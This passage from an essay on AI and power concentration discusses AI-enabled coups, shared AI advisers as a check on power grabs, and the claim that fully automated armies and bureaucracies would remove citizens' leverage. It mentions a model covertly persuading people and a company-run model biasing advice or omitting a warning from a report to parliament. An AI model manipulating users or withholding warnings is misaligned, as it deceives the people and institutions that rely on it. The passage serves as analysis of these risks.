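Nuclear weapons may make sabotage less necessary. Pimpale notes that an actor with a decisive advantage would have to either survive a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation or prevent it, by killing the rival's leaders before they could give the order or destroying all its missiles and submarines. This would be very hard, so nuclear powers have some protection if they fall behind. Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection, and a rival could still peacefully outgrow the countries that have them.

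### Can shared advice keep power in check?

Foreign rivals don't protect a country from a small group within it. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a few people with exclusive access to the best AI for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons could seize control of a state. One of their remedies is to share these capabilities among several independent bodies.

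Shared AI advice could help a society notice a gradual power grab. A leader who wants to stay in power illegally may start with a dozen small changes to the courts, the army and the election rules, each of which looks harmless. A legislature, a newspaper and an opposition party that all had good AI advisers could ask what the changes would do together. The strategy-stealing argument also supports sharing AI advice. People planning a coup usually have far fewer resources than everyone else combined, so if everyone has equally good advice, the majority should win.

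But the members of the majority each decide separately. A soldier who knows his orders are illegal may still obey if he expects the other soldiers to. AI advisers might help by showing people how many others would refuse, though a government that controlled the network could block or fake this information.

Who runs the advisers also matters. If most citizens and officials relied on one company's model, the company could bias its advice on questions where its own power was at stake. The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion is only mildly reassuring. The chatbot barely changed people's views on basic income, but nobody would have a chance to resist if a model left a warning out of a report to parliament. Advisers from several competing companies would be safer, and open models would be safer still in one respect, because nobody can switch them off.

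The most serious limit on shared advice is that knowing about a coup helps people only if their refusal to cooperate would matter. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AI systems "does not need humans". He estimated that with one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. If AI systems did the work of the army and the civil service, citizens with excellent advice could see exactly what was happening but have no leverage from threatening to strike or mutiny.
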